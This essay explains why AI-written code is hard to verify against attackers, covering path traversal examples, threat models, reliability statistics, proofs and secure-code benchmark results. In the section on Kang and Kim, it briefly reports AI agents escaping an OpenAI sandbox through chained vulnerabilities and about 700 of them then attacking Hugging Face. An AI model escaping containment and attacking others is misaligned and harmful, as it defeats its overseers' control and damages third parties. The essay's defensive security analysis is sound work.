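# Verifying AI-generated code when adversaries actively search for its flaws

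## What it means to verify code, and who might attack it

Software verification means establishing that a program does what its makers want and avoids what they forbid. For most of the history of computing, people verified code that other people had written, but AI models now write much of the code. According to Google's April announcement *Cloud Next '26* (2026), 75% of all new code at the company is AI-generated and approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous fall. Fortune (2026) reported in June that AI writes more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey average of 42% for 2025, but this is based on 979 software professionals, all of them AI users, estimating the share in their own work.

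Much of this code comes from coding agents, which are AI models that read, write, run and test code in a project with little human help. The person who asked for the program typically tries it out and sees that it works, but seldom reads the code. Trying a program out is a reasonable way to learn whether it works for people who use it as intended, but it shows much less about what happens when someone studies the program to misuse it.

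### A function that unpacks archives

Take a web service that lets customers upload an archive, such as a ZIP file, and unpacks it into a folder of their own. Customer 42's folder is `/srv/uploads/42`. An archive is essentially a list of entries, and each entry holds a file name and the file's contents. A coding agent might write the unpacking function like this:

```
def unpack(archive, folder):
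    for entry in archive:
        path = join(folder, entry.name)
        write(path, entry.contents)
```

For each entry, the function joins the folder's path to the entry's name and writes the contents to the resulting path. An entry named `holiday/beach.jpg` goes to `/srv/uploads/42/holiday/beach.jpg`, as intended.

But whoever made the archive also chose the file names in it. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder". An entry named `../../app/settings.py` gives the path `/srv/uploads/42/../../app/settings.py`, which the operating system resolves to `/srv/app/settings.py`. If the service keeps its own program in `/srv/app` and has permission to write there, extracting the archive replaces part of that program with the customer's file, and the service will run the customer's code the next time it loads that file. A short script can produce names like this, though ordinary archiving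 software normally does not.

The missing check on the name is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that lets someone break a security rule. Here the rule is that customers write only in their own folders. The crafted archive is an *exploit*, an input or program that makes a vulnerable system break such a rule. The distinction matters because a vulnerability can sit in a program for years before anyone builds an exploit for it, and blocking one exploit may not remove the vulnerability. For example, if a filter rejects only the name `../../app/settings.py`, an attacker can still reach every other file by using a different name.

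Security researchers keep a public catalogue of types of weakness, the Common Weakness Enumeration (*CWE*), which lists this type as CWE-22, path traversal. A *CVE* (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public record of one specific vulnerability. If the function above were part of a published library, its flaw would get its own CVE number and be classified under CWE-22.

Path traversal is a well-known mistake. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, assembled 150 scenarios from real vulnerabilities in order to test coding agents, and 18 of them are path traversal, more than any of the other 23 types in the set. (They chose the scenarios partly for severity and for balance between programming languages, so the count does not measure how common the mistake is.)

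### Functional tests and security tests

A *functional test* checks that a program gives the right result on a chosen ordinary input. One such test for the unpacking function uploads an archive of three photographs and checks that the folder then contains three photographs. Others might use an empty archive or one with nested folders. The four lines of code above can pass all of these tests.

A *security test* runs an attack against the running program and checks whether it succeeds. Here it would upload the crafted archive and then check `/srv/app/settings.py`. If the file has changed, the program fails the test.

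Good security tests are hard to write. Wu and colleagues took most of their scenarios from an existing collection and found that many of its security tests only searched the program's text for a keyword from the known repair, without attacking the program. A program could therefore pass by including that keyword in a comment. The researchers had the tests rewritten and then checked them with two controls. First, the original, vulnerable code had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, while the repaired code had to pass both. Second, the vulnerable code had to still fail the security tests after every line of the repair was pasted in as a comment, which doesn't change how the program runs.

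Security tests also mean little on their own. A function that rejects every archive would pass a test that checks for files written outside its folder, but it would be useless. Wu and colleagues therefore count an attempt as a success only if it passes both the functional and security tests.

One of their cases resembles the running example. An agent built on the model Kimi-K3 had to rewrite a missing Java component that imports archives whose entries are in YAML, a text format for structured data. It read eleven other files for context, wrote a 207-line component, compiled the project and wrote its own tests. Those tests exposed a bug in the handling of corrupt archives, which the agent fixed, and the number of checks grew from 27 to 33. The component then passed all 14 of the benchmark's functional tests but failed all four security tests. The flaw was unsafe YAML loading, not path traversal.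 The agent had called the YAML library's default loader, which let an uploader use tags in the uploaded text to choose which program objects the server created. Agents running two other models used the library's safe loader and passed every test.

By ordinary standards this code was fairly well tested, but the tests did not include a hostile uploader. This outcome is not rare. Even the best agent in the benchmark delivered code that was both working and secure on only about a quarter of the tasks.

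### Who the attacker is

Whether the unpacking function is secure depends on who is trying to break it. A *threat model* is a statement of who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they must be kept from doing. In one possible threat model for the archive service, the attacker is anyone with a customer account. They can upload archives with any contents, as often as they like, and see how the service responds. They must not be able to read, change or delete a file outside their own folder.

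That statement does not cover an employee who can log in to the server. Such an employee does not need a crafted archive, and a perfect unpacking function would not stop them, so a company that worries about its employees needs a different threat model and different defenses. The statement also does not forbid filling up the disk, so a small archive that expands to many gigabytes could bring the service down for everyone without breaking the rule. Perhaps the company handles that elsewhere, or perhaps nobody thought of it.

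Threat models can also change while the code stays the same. Suppose the company first used the function only on archives that its own software had produced. No hostile name could reach it, so leaving out the check did no harm. A year later another team, or another agent, finds the working function in the project and connects it to the public upload page.

How much effort the attacker can spend is harder to specify. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that an attacker with a stronger AI model, better hardware or some insight into where to look will often have an advantage over the defender's own checks. Attackers' tools also improve after the code ships, so a program written today may not withstand attacks that use next year's models. A threat model that assumes a weak or hurried attacker therefore soon goes out of date, and for software that will run for years it is safer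 to assume that someone will eventually find any working exploit.

### What each method takes in and gives out

Livshits describes three roles in securing AI-written code today: a generator produces the code, a checker analyzes it, and an attacker tries to break it. AI models can fill any of these roles. Most of the methods that checkers and attackers use are older than the models, and they differ in what a person must supply and in the results they produce.

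**Testing** runs a program on a list of inputs and reports whether each one gives the expected result. A failed test shows that something is wrong, provided the test itself is right. Testing only covers inputs that a person or model has thought of.

**Fuzzing** removes part of that limit by running a program on very many generated inputs to look for crashes and other violations. The user supplies the program, usually a few sample inputs, and a rule for recognizing violations. The fuzzer repeatedly alters the samples and keeps any input that breaks the rule. But a fuzzer that looks only for crashes could generate a file name full of dots, pass it to the unpacking function and record nothing, because the function writes the file to the wrong place without crashing. To catch this, the user has to add a rule that no file outside the folder may change.

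A **static analysis** tool checks code against a set of rules without running it and returns a list of warnings, each tied to a place in the code. One common kind of rule traces data from an outside source to a dangerous operation. It would flag the function above because `entry.name` goes straight from the upload into the path for `write`. The tool may also flag a safe function whose check it does not recognize. Livshits lists such false alarms and difficulty with large codebases among the method's traditional drawbacks.

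**Red-teaming** means having people or AI systems attack a product, with permission, to find its flaws before real attackers do. The red team gets access to the product, rules about what it may touch and limited time. If it succeeds, it produces a working exploit, which is hard to dispute. A failure to find one is harder to interpret because, as Livshits puts it, "not found" often just means "not reached". The red team had to work safely and within a budget, whereas a real attacker can concentrate on a single target for as long as they like.

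**Formal verification** produces a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification on every input the proof covers. A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must and must not do. For the unpacking function, it could include the requirement that running the function leaves every file outside the folder unchanged. The user supplies the program, the specification and a set of assumptions about everything the program relies on, such as the operating system. If the proof fails, the program may be wrong, or it may be right and the tool may need more help to prove it.

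### Three meanings of "verified"

Engineers use the word "verified" for the results of all these methods, and it can stand for claims of very different strength.

Verifying code may mean only that it passed some checks, such as when the tests succeeded, the fuzzer ran overnight and found nothing, and the static analysis tool printed no warnings. The four-line function above is verified in this sense if its tests contain only photographs, even though anyone with an account can take over the server.

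A stronger claim is that someone has proved a stated property of the code. Suppose a programmer repairs the function so that it resolves each path and refuses any that does not begin with `/srv/uploads/42`, then proves that every file the function writes for customer 42 has a path beginning with that text. The proof covers every possible archive, including those no tester would think of, and the attack on `/srv/app/settings.py` no longer works. Now customer 42 uploads an entry named `../420/invoice.pdf`, which resolves to `/srv/uploads/420/invoice.pdf`. That path also begins with `/srv/uploads/42`, so the function accepts it and overwrites an invoice in customer 420's folder, even though the proof is correct. Requiring the path to begin with `/srv/uploads/42/`, with a slash at the end, would have prevented this.

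What customer 420 needs is a third claim, that no attacker within the stated threat model can break the system. A little notation makes it easier to compare this with the other two. Let *A* be the set of everything the threat model allows the attacker to do, and let *R* be the rule they must not break. The security claim is then

> for every action *a* in *A*, the running system's response to *a* does not break *R*.

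A hundred security tests establish this for a hundred members of *A*, but *A* is usually far too large to test every member. A proof instead establishes that for every input in some set *X*, the program has some property *P*. The security claim follows only if we also assume that *X* includes everything in *A* that can affect the program, that *P* is enough to guarantee *R*, and that the real machine behaves as the proof assumes.

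In the invoice example, the middle premise failed, because a path that begins with the right text can still lead to the wrong folder. The other two premises can also fail without anyone noticing. A proof that considers one upload at a time doesn't cover an attacker who sends two at once in the hope that they interfere with each other. A proof that treats paths as plain text assumes that no folder on the disk is a link to somewhere else, but many archive formats can store links. The problem in verifying code against adversaries is that passing some checks or proving some property doesn't show that an attacker who keeps looking will not get in.

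## Why evidence from ordinary use does not hold against an attacker

Suppose the archive service has unpacked 3,000 customer archives and put every file in the right place. This is evidence that it will keep working for ordinary customers, and statisticians can estimate how strong that evidence is.

### What a clean record shows

Let *p* be the probability that the function mishandles an archive picked at random from those that customers send. The probability that it handles *n* such archives correctly is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 1 in 1,000, a run of 3,000 successes would happen only about 5% of the time, so such a run gives 95% confidence that *p* is at most 1 in 1,000. For other values of *n*, setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Drug researchers use the same *rule of three*. When no patient in a trial suffers a particular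 side effect, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives 3 divided by the number of patients as the upper limit on its risk.

The rule only works if future archives come from the same mix as past ones. Engineers call the probabilities with which inputs turn up in real use the *operational profile*. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) makes it a condition of statistical testing that each test case is as likely in the tests as in operation. To see why, let *F* be the set of inputs that the program mishandles, and let *Q*(*x*) be the probability that the next input is *x*. Then

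> *p* = the sum of *Q*(*x*) over every input *x* in *F*.

So *p* describes the program and its users together. If the users change, *p* can change without anyone touching the code.

Test evidence can stop holding when a program's inputs change, even if nobody means any harm. Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999), report from their own experience that a debugging team soon stops finding many bugs, and that the next tester often finds important ones quite quickly. Bishop, in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002), calculated how much an upper limit on the failure rate must rise when the profile, or mix of inputs, changes. In a small example, a program has two branches of equal length, and 99% of test inputs go down one of them. If users later divide evenly between the branches, the limit rises 17-fold, almost entirely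 because of the branch that was tested less. Bishop also studied a program that decides when to shut down a nuclear reactor. When it was tested with sensor values near the middle of their range, a switch to values near the edges raised the limit 346-fold. The largest increase that any later profile could cause was 1,059-fold.

That ceiling does not hold against an attacker. Bishop's method tracks how often each block of code runs and assumes that the mix of harmless and harmful values reaching the block stays the same. In the unpacking function, the line that builds the path runs once per entry, whether the entry is harmless or malicious. When an attacker starts uploading archives, the line still runs once per entry, but its failure rate rises from almost zero on ordinary archives to one on the attacker's.

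### An attacker chooses the input

Here is a more extreme case. Suppose a coding agent leaves a debugging shortcut in a login function:

```
def login(user, token):
    if token == 0x9F3A6C21D40B7E58:
        return admin_session()
    return check(user, token)
```

The token is a 64-bit number, so a random token opens the administrator's session with probability 2^−64, or about 1 in 18 billion billion. A tester who tried a billion random tokens every second would need 585 years on average to hit the right one. After a year of such testing without a failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1 in 10 quadrillion. That bound would be correct for random tokens, but someone who reads the code can open the session on the first attempt.

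In the notation above, the attacker picks *Q*. Once they know one member of *F*, they can give it all the probability, making *p* equal to 1. How rare the bad inputs are in ordinary use matters only insofar as it makes them harder to find.

*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) examines how much of reliability statistics still applies when failures are caused by "deliberately malign attackers" instead of "merely randomly perverse nature". It proposes measuring security against the attacker's effort instead of time, as the probability that the next breach will take more than a given amount of effort. Time is a poor substitute because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. A year without a breach of the archive service might mean that the service is secure, or that nobody has tried a file name with dots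 in it.

Effort has its own difficulty because attackers learn. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of someone guessing passwords from a list of *n* possibilities without repeating any. After *m* failures, the next guess succeeds with probability 1/(*n* − *m*), which rises with each failure. Attackers also drop approaches that look exhausted and invent new ones, so the researchers conclude that security never has a fixed operational profile. They were not sure how much this matters, since to the system's owner an invented attack and a freak accident both look like an input nobody thought of. But an owner can estimate from past experience how often freak accidents happen, and the login function shows how inaccurate the same estimate can be for attacks.

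### A race between two searchers

Defenders can read code too, and they often have more people and better access. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), used a simple calculation to argue that this may not be enough. He supposed that a large product has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. The attacker can test for only 1,000 hours a year, while the defender has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours.

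An hour of testing has a one in a billion chance of finding any given bug. With a million bugs, it has a one in a thousand chance of finding some bug, so the attacker, with 1,000 hours in the year, expects to find about one. The defender, with 10 million hours, expects to find about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so there is a 1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but those figures would require 100 million hours. The correction strengthens the argument, because the defender does 10,000 times as much testing as the attacker and still has a 99% chance of missing the attacker's bug.

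Those hours are for human testers. Suppose AI models give both sides 1,000 times as many, and the defender searches first and fixes every bug it finds. The probability that a bug survives *t* hours of searching is *e*^(−*t*/10^9). That is 0.99 after 10 million hours, but *e*^−10, or about 0.000045, after 10 billion.

| | Anderson's hours | 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's search | 10 million hours | 10 billion hours |
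| Bugs left after the defender's fixes | about 990,000 | about 45 |
| Attacker's search | 1,000 hours | 1 million hours |
| Bugs the attacker then expects to find | about 1 | about 0.05 |

The ratio between the two sides has not changed, but the attacker now probably fails because the defender has begun to run out of bugs to find.

This favorable result depends on many assumptions. The defender must finish before the attacker starts, every fix must work without adding a new bug, all users must install the fixes, and nobody may add new code in the meantime. Both sides must draw at random from the same set of bugs, and an hour of the defender's search must be as effective as an hour of the attacker's. The calculation also assumes that every bug is equally hard to find, and the result depends almost entirely on this assumption.

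### When some bugs are much harder to find than others

Real bugs vary widely in how hard they are to find. Suppose a bug causes failures at a rate of *ε* per hour of random testing. It survives *t* hours with probability *e*^(−*εt*), so after that much testing and fixing it contributes *ε* · *e*^(−*εt*) to the program's expected failure rate. An easy bug contributes little because someone has probably fixed it, and a very hard bug because it rarely causes a failure. The contribution is largest when *ε* = 1/*t*, where it equals 1/(*et*). Bishop therefore derives a worst-case limit of *N*/(*et*) on the expected failure rate after *t* hours for a program with *N* bugs of any difficulty.

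Now suppose the bugs are spread evenly over the scales of difficulty, with as many that take between 1,000 and 10,000 hours to appear as between 10,000 and 100,000. The number of bugs with rates near *ε* is then proportional to 1/*ε*. If *K* is the constant of proportionality, the total failure rate is

> *E*(*t*) = ∫ *ε* · (*K*/*ε*) · *e*^(−*εt*) d*ε* = *K* ∫ *e*^(−*εt*) d*ε* ≈ *K*/*t*.

The chance that any one bug survives testing falls exponentially with testing time, but the failure rate of the whole program falls only as *K*/*t*, where *t* is the testing time and *K* is a constant. Doubling the testing therefore only halves the failure rate. Brady and colleagues use an argument from thermodynamics to show that large systems should follow this law over a wide range of *t*, and they find good agreement with an earlier study of bugs in commercial software. The law also matches a rule of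 thumb among safety engineers that software needs at least 10,000 hours of testing if it should run 10,000 hours between failures.

The law changes how many bugs an attacker can expect to find. After the defender has searched for *d* hours, bugs turn up at the rate *K*/*d*, so an attacker who then searches for a much shorter time of *a* hours expects to find about *K* · *a*/*d* of them. Multiplying both times by 1,000 leaves this number unchanged, because the defender removes more of the easier bugs but the attacker has time to find harder ones. If *K* is 10,000, the attacker expects to find one bug with either Anderson's original hours or the larger ones.

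How much inexpensive, plentiful search helps defenders depends on how hard the remaining bugs are to find. A defender can find them all if they are about equally hard, but has to keep increasing its lead if there are always harder ones left. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* cites Eric Rescorla's 2004 analysis of vulnerability databases, which found that discovery was reducing the number of remaining vulnerabilities very slowly, if at all. This fits the *K*/*t* law, but it also fits Anderson's case of a million equally hard bugs when little searching has been done. Data from searches on today's scale, such as estimates of remaining flaws from fuzzing, would do more to show which is right.

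### Whether secret code helps

A company might try to gain an advantage over attackers by keeping its source code private. In 2002 Anderson proved that, under the standard assumptions of reliability theory, this makes no difference in the long run.

Suppose that hiding the code makes every bug take *λ* times as long to find. If the testers had the source for *t* hours of testing but the attacker does not, hiding the code lowers the attacker's success rate from *K*/*t* to *K*/(*λt*). But if the testers also worked without the source, their *t* hours achieved only as much as *t*/*λ* hours with it. The attacker's success rate is then (1/*λ*) · *K*/(*t*/*λ*). The *λ*s cancel to leave *K*/*t*, the same rate as with open code, because opening the code speeds up both sides by the same factor.

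The cancellation requires most of the testing to happen under the conditions the attacker will face. Anderson thought this realistic for commercial software, because tens of thousands of outside testers without source code would soon outweigh a few dozen insiders who had it. It is less realistic for a company that runs AI models over its own private code while outsiders can only send requests to the finished service. Most of the searching then uses access that attackers lack, so the defender keeps an advantage of *λ* until the code leaks or someone reconstructs it.

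Anderson also assumed that there are enough independent bugs for statistics to apply, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one immediately. He presented the theorem mainly to identify the conditions that matter in practice, much as economists use theorems about ideal auctions, and he described many ways they fail.

Fixes are often late. On average, IBM fixed a bug in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported it. When Anderson was writing, most attacks over networks used vulnerabilities that already had a fix.

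Bugs are often related. The security processors that protect bank customers' PINs had gone some 20 years without a known attack, mostly because few people outside the payment industry had paid them any attention. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more followed quickly, and the technology became largely ineffective.

New code is another problem, and coding agents make it more pressing. New code still contains the kind of easy bugs that testing has removed from older code. Anderson expects software to settle at a lower level of dependability when its makers add code faster. Attackers know that new code is weaker, and one advantage of seeing the source is that they can tell which parts are new.

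Finally, the two sides do not search equally well. Anderson argues that hostile testers are much better at security testing, and that people who attack a product after its release are often far better at finding its flaws than the evaluators the vendor hired. He gives the example of Sky TV, which encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s. Students in Germany no longer had a legal way to watch it, so they worked hard to break the encryption. If an attacker's hour is as productive as *h* of the defender's, the attacker's success rate rises from *K*/*t* to *hK*/*t*, and the defender needs *h* times as much testing to compensate. This is a reason to discount even extensive testing by people who want the product to pass, since a thousand hours of it may find no more than an attacker would in a few dozen.

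### Ways out of the trap

In his 2001 paper, Anderson considered three ways in which a defender might escape the arithmetic of the million bugs.

If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, the attacker needs about 100,000 hours to find a useful one. Anderson imagines the attacker recruiting 100 volunteers or trading information with other attackers to make up that time. The extra work is a real obstacle for the attacker, but it doesn't help the defender, who still has only a 1% chance of finding the same bug in ten million hours of testing.

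Removing a whole class of bugs with one change may be more promising. Anderson's example is the stack overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a region of memory. If half of the security-critical bugs are stack overflows, a new compiler might remove them all. In the archive service, the company could replace all the code that builds paths from customers' file names with a single library function that rejects any path outside the customer's folder. This would also fix code that no tester had looked at, so the defender would no longer have to find each such bug before the attacker does.

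The remaining option is to make the security-critical part of the system so small that the defender can find all its bugs. Engineers have understood this since the early 1970s, and containment measures such as letting the unpacking program write to only one folder follow the same idea. Anderson doubted that the big vendors would adopt it soon, because it would make applications harder to develop and so drive developers away. This economic objection may matter less now that AI models do much of the programming.

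When defenders remove a class of bugs or shrink the critical part, they stop relying on having searched more than the attacker and instead look for a reason why a certain kind of attack cannot work at all.

### One exploit against every input

The attacker and the defender also have to prove different kinds of statements. The attacker must show that *some* input makes the program break a rule within some number of steps, which logicians call a Σ₁ statement. Producing the input is enough, because anyone can check it by running the program. The defender must show that *no* input makes the program break a rule after any number of steps, which is a Π₁ statement. A list of passed tests cannot prove this unless it covers every case.

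*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, November 2026) proves that even if an AI model trained on every exploit ever written searches a program and finds nothing, this does not in general justify concluding that the program has no exploitable flaws.

In Kang and Kim's setup, a proposer suggests inputs that might break a given program, and a checker runs the program on each one. The proposer may be any computable procedure, including an AI model. If an input breaks the program, the answer is "unsafe", which is always correct. If none has done so by the time a fixed budget runs out, the answer is "no violation found". Kang and Kim show that for every proposer and every computable budget, infinitely many unsafe programs get the answer "no violation found".

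The proof is short. Suppose the procedure were wrong about only finitely many programs. Someone could then list those programs in a table and have the procedure check the table first. The corrected procedure would sort every program into safe and unsafe without error. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that some questions about programs have no such procedure, and in its modern form his result covers the question of whether a program ever finishes. To connect the two, take a program that is known to be unsafe and put an arbitrary harmless computation in front of it. The combined program is unsafe exactly when the computation finishes, so a perfect sorter of safe and unsafe programs would also answer Turing's question, which is impossible. (This assumes that the computation in front neither breaks the rule itself nor prevents the unsafe program from doing so afterwards.)

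Even an unlimited search budget cannot show that a program is safe. A search that eventually tries every input will find any exploit that exists, but on a safe program it runs forever, and an observer can never tell that it will. A better proposer finds more exploits on the same budget by changing the order in which the search tries candidates.

The infinitely many programs in the theorem may include few that people write, so the result is compatible with a model that overlooks a flaw in only one real program out of a billion. If such a model reported no flaw, that would be excellent evidence that the program had none, though still not a proof. Kang and Kim hold that a clean test record gives no assurance at all about a system's next input, but that follows from their definition of assurance, which requires a proof and allows no degrees. The rule of three does provide evidence about the next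 input if it arrives at random, but an attacker chooses the input deliberately.

Kang and Kim treat the defender's problem as infinite for practical purposes. Computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state that a program can reach, but a machine with *n* bits of memory has up to 2^*n* states, and *n* is in the billions. Their main example is the sandbox, or isolated environment, in which OpenAI was running AI agents in July 2026. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox. The agents got out by combining several previously unknown vulnerabilities, and about 700 of them went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face.

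Turing's result rules out a single method that gives the right answer for all programs, but people may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe. Kang and Kim describe the usual form of such a proof, which uses an *invariant*, a property that is true at the start, stays true after every step of the program and rules out a violation. Suppose the unpacking function resolves each path and refuses any that does not begin with `/srv/uploads/42/`. A suitable invariant is that every file the function has written so far lies inside that folder. This is true at the start, when the function has written nothing. Each pass through the loop either refuses the entry or writes one more file inside the folder, so the property stays true. It therefore holds for archives of any length with any names in them, provided the computer behaves as the proof assumes.

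Some safe programs have no proof in a given logical system, and engineers have no general rule for when to stop looking for one. But once someone finds a proof, a machine can check it, just as it can check an exploit. A thousand faulty proofs from an AI model waste only computing time, and one correct proof is enough to cover every input.

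## How often AI-written code is vulnerable

Most AI-written code ships without a proof, so anyone who relies on it needs to know roughly how often it contains a flaw an attacker could exploit.

### How researchers measure the rate

To measure how often AI-written code is vulnerable, researchers test for weaknesses they already know, because nobody can be sure of finding every vulnerability in a random sample of programs. They pick a task in which one of these weaknesses could occur, such as unpacking an archive, and describe what the code must do without mentioning security. They then check separately whether the AI's code works and whether it contains the weakness. Leaving security out of the request imitates *vibe coding*, in which a user states what the software should do and leaves the rest to an agent.

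This method produces two rates that are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, 90 of its programs work, and 25 of those 90 also withstand the attack. Then 25% of the attempts produce a working, secure program, but 72% of the working programs are vulnerable. The second figure matters more to someone who accepts a program once it works.

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2021), an early study of AI-written code, found that about 40% of security-relevant completions were vulnerable, according to Wu and colleagues.

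### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

Wu and colleagues published a benchmark in October 2026. Of its 150 scenarios, 115 come from public CVEs, and security experts built the other 35 from flaws in their companies' Java code. For each scenario, the researchers deleted code from the vulnerable project in three ways, which gave 450 tasks. In a function task, the agent fills in only the functions that contained the flaw, 155 lines on average. In a file task, it rewrites whole files. In a repository task, it rebuilds up to about 8,000 lines of the project's source, or all of it if the project is small enough.

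The specifications had to describe the missing code without hinting at the flaw or its repair. An AI agent drafted them without access to the repair. A second agent, with access to it, rewrote any clause that was not true of both the vulnerable and the repaired code. Five security experts then reviewed the result. The researchers also deleted the project's version history, compiled copies and package caches, and cut off the network, so that the agents writing the missing code could not look up the original.

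Besides the controls against graders that only match text, the researchers tested every task with an agent that did nothing. It should have failed both sets of tests, but it passed at least one on eight of 762 candidate tasks, mostly because the service could not start without the missing code, so every attack on it failed. They dropped those scenarios.

Six agents then attempted each of the 450 tasks once, at their highest reasoning settings.

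| Model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

Models that were better at writing working code did not make that code more secure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed far more functional tests than GLM-5.3, but its working code was secure just as often. Kimi-K3 produced the most working code, but its code was the least secure.

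Several of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Qwen3.8-Max drafted the tests and specifications. The researchers see no sign that this gave Qwen3.8-Max an advantage, since it finished third. Anthropic's safety filters rejected some of Claude Fable 5's attempts, so its rate may be slightly too low.

### What changed the rate

Taking more turns (steps of reading, writing or running code) per task did not make the code more secure. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest turns and produced secure solutions to the most tasks, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many turns. For most models, secure solutions took about as many turns as vulnerable ones.

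GPT-5.6-Sol's rate of working and secure code unexpectedly rose from 20.0% on function tasks to 30.7% on the larger repository tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate fell from 22.7% to 16.0%, although Wu and colleagues describe the rate as flat or rising for every model. It fell because less of DeepSeek's code worked. The secure share of its working code stayed at about 26% or 27%, and that share rose for the other five models.

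The researchers suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce the original design, including its flaw, whereas an agent building a whole module chooses its own checks. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) similarly found that agents carry over flaws from surrounding code. Whatever the reason, success at one scope is a poor predictor of success at the others. Claude Fable 5 secured all three versions of a scenario only 12% of the time.

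The type of weakness made the largest difference:

| Type of weakness | Scenarios | Working and secure, all six models |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 34.3% |
| Paths and file uploads | 24 | 24.3% |
| Injection of commands or code | 40 | 23.9% |
| Unsafe loading of data objects | 7 | 19.0% |
| Access control | 24 | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | 2.4% |
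| Information exposure | 8 | 0.7% |

In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to fetch something it shouldn't, such as a page on the company's internal network. The six models produced secure code in three of 126 attempts at these tasks and in one of 144 attempts at the information exposure tasks.

Two cases show why the rates differ so much. In a task from libheif, an image library, the code had to follow references from one image to another, and the flaw was reading the first item of a list that might be empty. Five of the six agents checked for an empty list, although the specification did not cover that case. Careful programmers include this check whether or not they are thinking about attackers.

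The other task comes from syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. The missing code was a nine-line definition of settings that included a password. Syft includes its settings in reports that users publish, so the real repair keeps the password out of them. All six agents gave the password the same formatting labels as the settings around it, which put it in the reports. Claude Fable 5 checked that the settings appeared there and took this to be correct. The repair changes only two labels, but an agent has to consider who will read the reports to recognize that the change is needed.

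### Why other studies report different rates

Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, has run a similar test since 2025 and gets much higher rates. Its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (July 2026) gave an average pass rate of 56% across four rounds and more than 100 models. In October the company announced an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

The October improvement is smaller than it looks. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so part of the rise may come from adding newer models. Of the four types of flaw Veracode looks for, only cross-site scripting, where an attacker's text runs as a program in another visitor's browser, changed noticeably. Its pass rate rose from 15% to 18%, which would add less than one point to the average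 if the four types counted equally. Vonk also found that the four rates average 50.4%, not 62%, and Veracode does not explain the difference. Veracode presented 73% as a record, up from 68%, but it had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini in October 2025, so the top score would have risen by one point in a year.

Even so, 62% is far above any of Wu and colleagues' results. Better models do not explain the gap, because both groups tested GPT-5.6 Sol. In Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model*, it scored two points above GPT-5.5, which puts it at about 70%, but on the Last Secure Code Benchmark it passed the security tests on 25.8% of tasks.

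Differences between the tasks explain more of the gap. *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* describes Veracode's tests, in which models fill in the missing part of a single function from a comment. One example is a database query, which a program can build safely with a prepared statement or unsafely by joining pieces of text. Joining text can let an attacker insert their own database commands, which is called SQL injection. The safe method is standard, and models passed 83.7% of Veracode's SQL injection tests in October. Wu and colleagues based their SQL injection scenarios on flaws in real projects. When choosing among public CVEs, they favored large projects and repairs that changed many lines and files. Only 19.4% of attempts at the SQL injection scenarios produced code that was both working and secure.

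The two studies also grade code differently. Veracode uses its own static analysis tool, while Wu and colleagues run an average of about seven attacks per scenario, and a program must withstand all of them to pass. Even so, the pass rate for cross-site scripting was higher in their test, at 31.5% compared with 18% in Veracode's. This may be chance, since Wu and colleagues had only six such scenarios, or Veracode's tool may be flagging some safe code as vulnerable.

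Ilya Kabanov's study for the research organization The Weather Report had results closer to those of Wu and colleagues. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that Kabanov gave 200 tasks to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models produced working code 83% to 95% of the time, and code that was both working and secure 24% to 36% of the time. Checkmarx, which sells security testing and benefits from alarming results, paid for the study. According to Checkmarx's *The Weather Report*, Kabanov's organization kept full control of the design and conclusions.

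Kabanov took the tasks from two existing benchmarks. CyberSecEval tests short snippets, and SusVibes tests new features in real projects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built SusVibes from 186 feature requests, and an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet solved only 11.8% of them both correctly and securely. The rate is low partly because the model is older, but the grader may also contribute. Wu and colleagues examined one public SusVibes test and found that it checks whether the code calls a particular protective function, so a program that blocked the attack another way would fail. Zhao and colleagues revised their tests to reduce this problem. BaxBench, another earlier benchmark, avoids it by having models write complete web services and then running attacks against those services.

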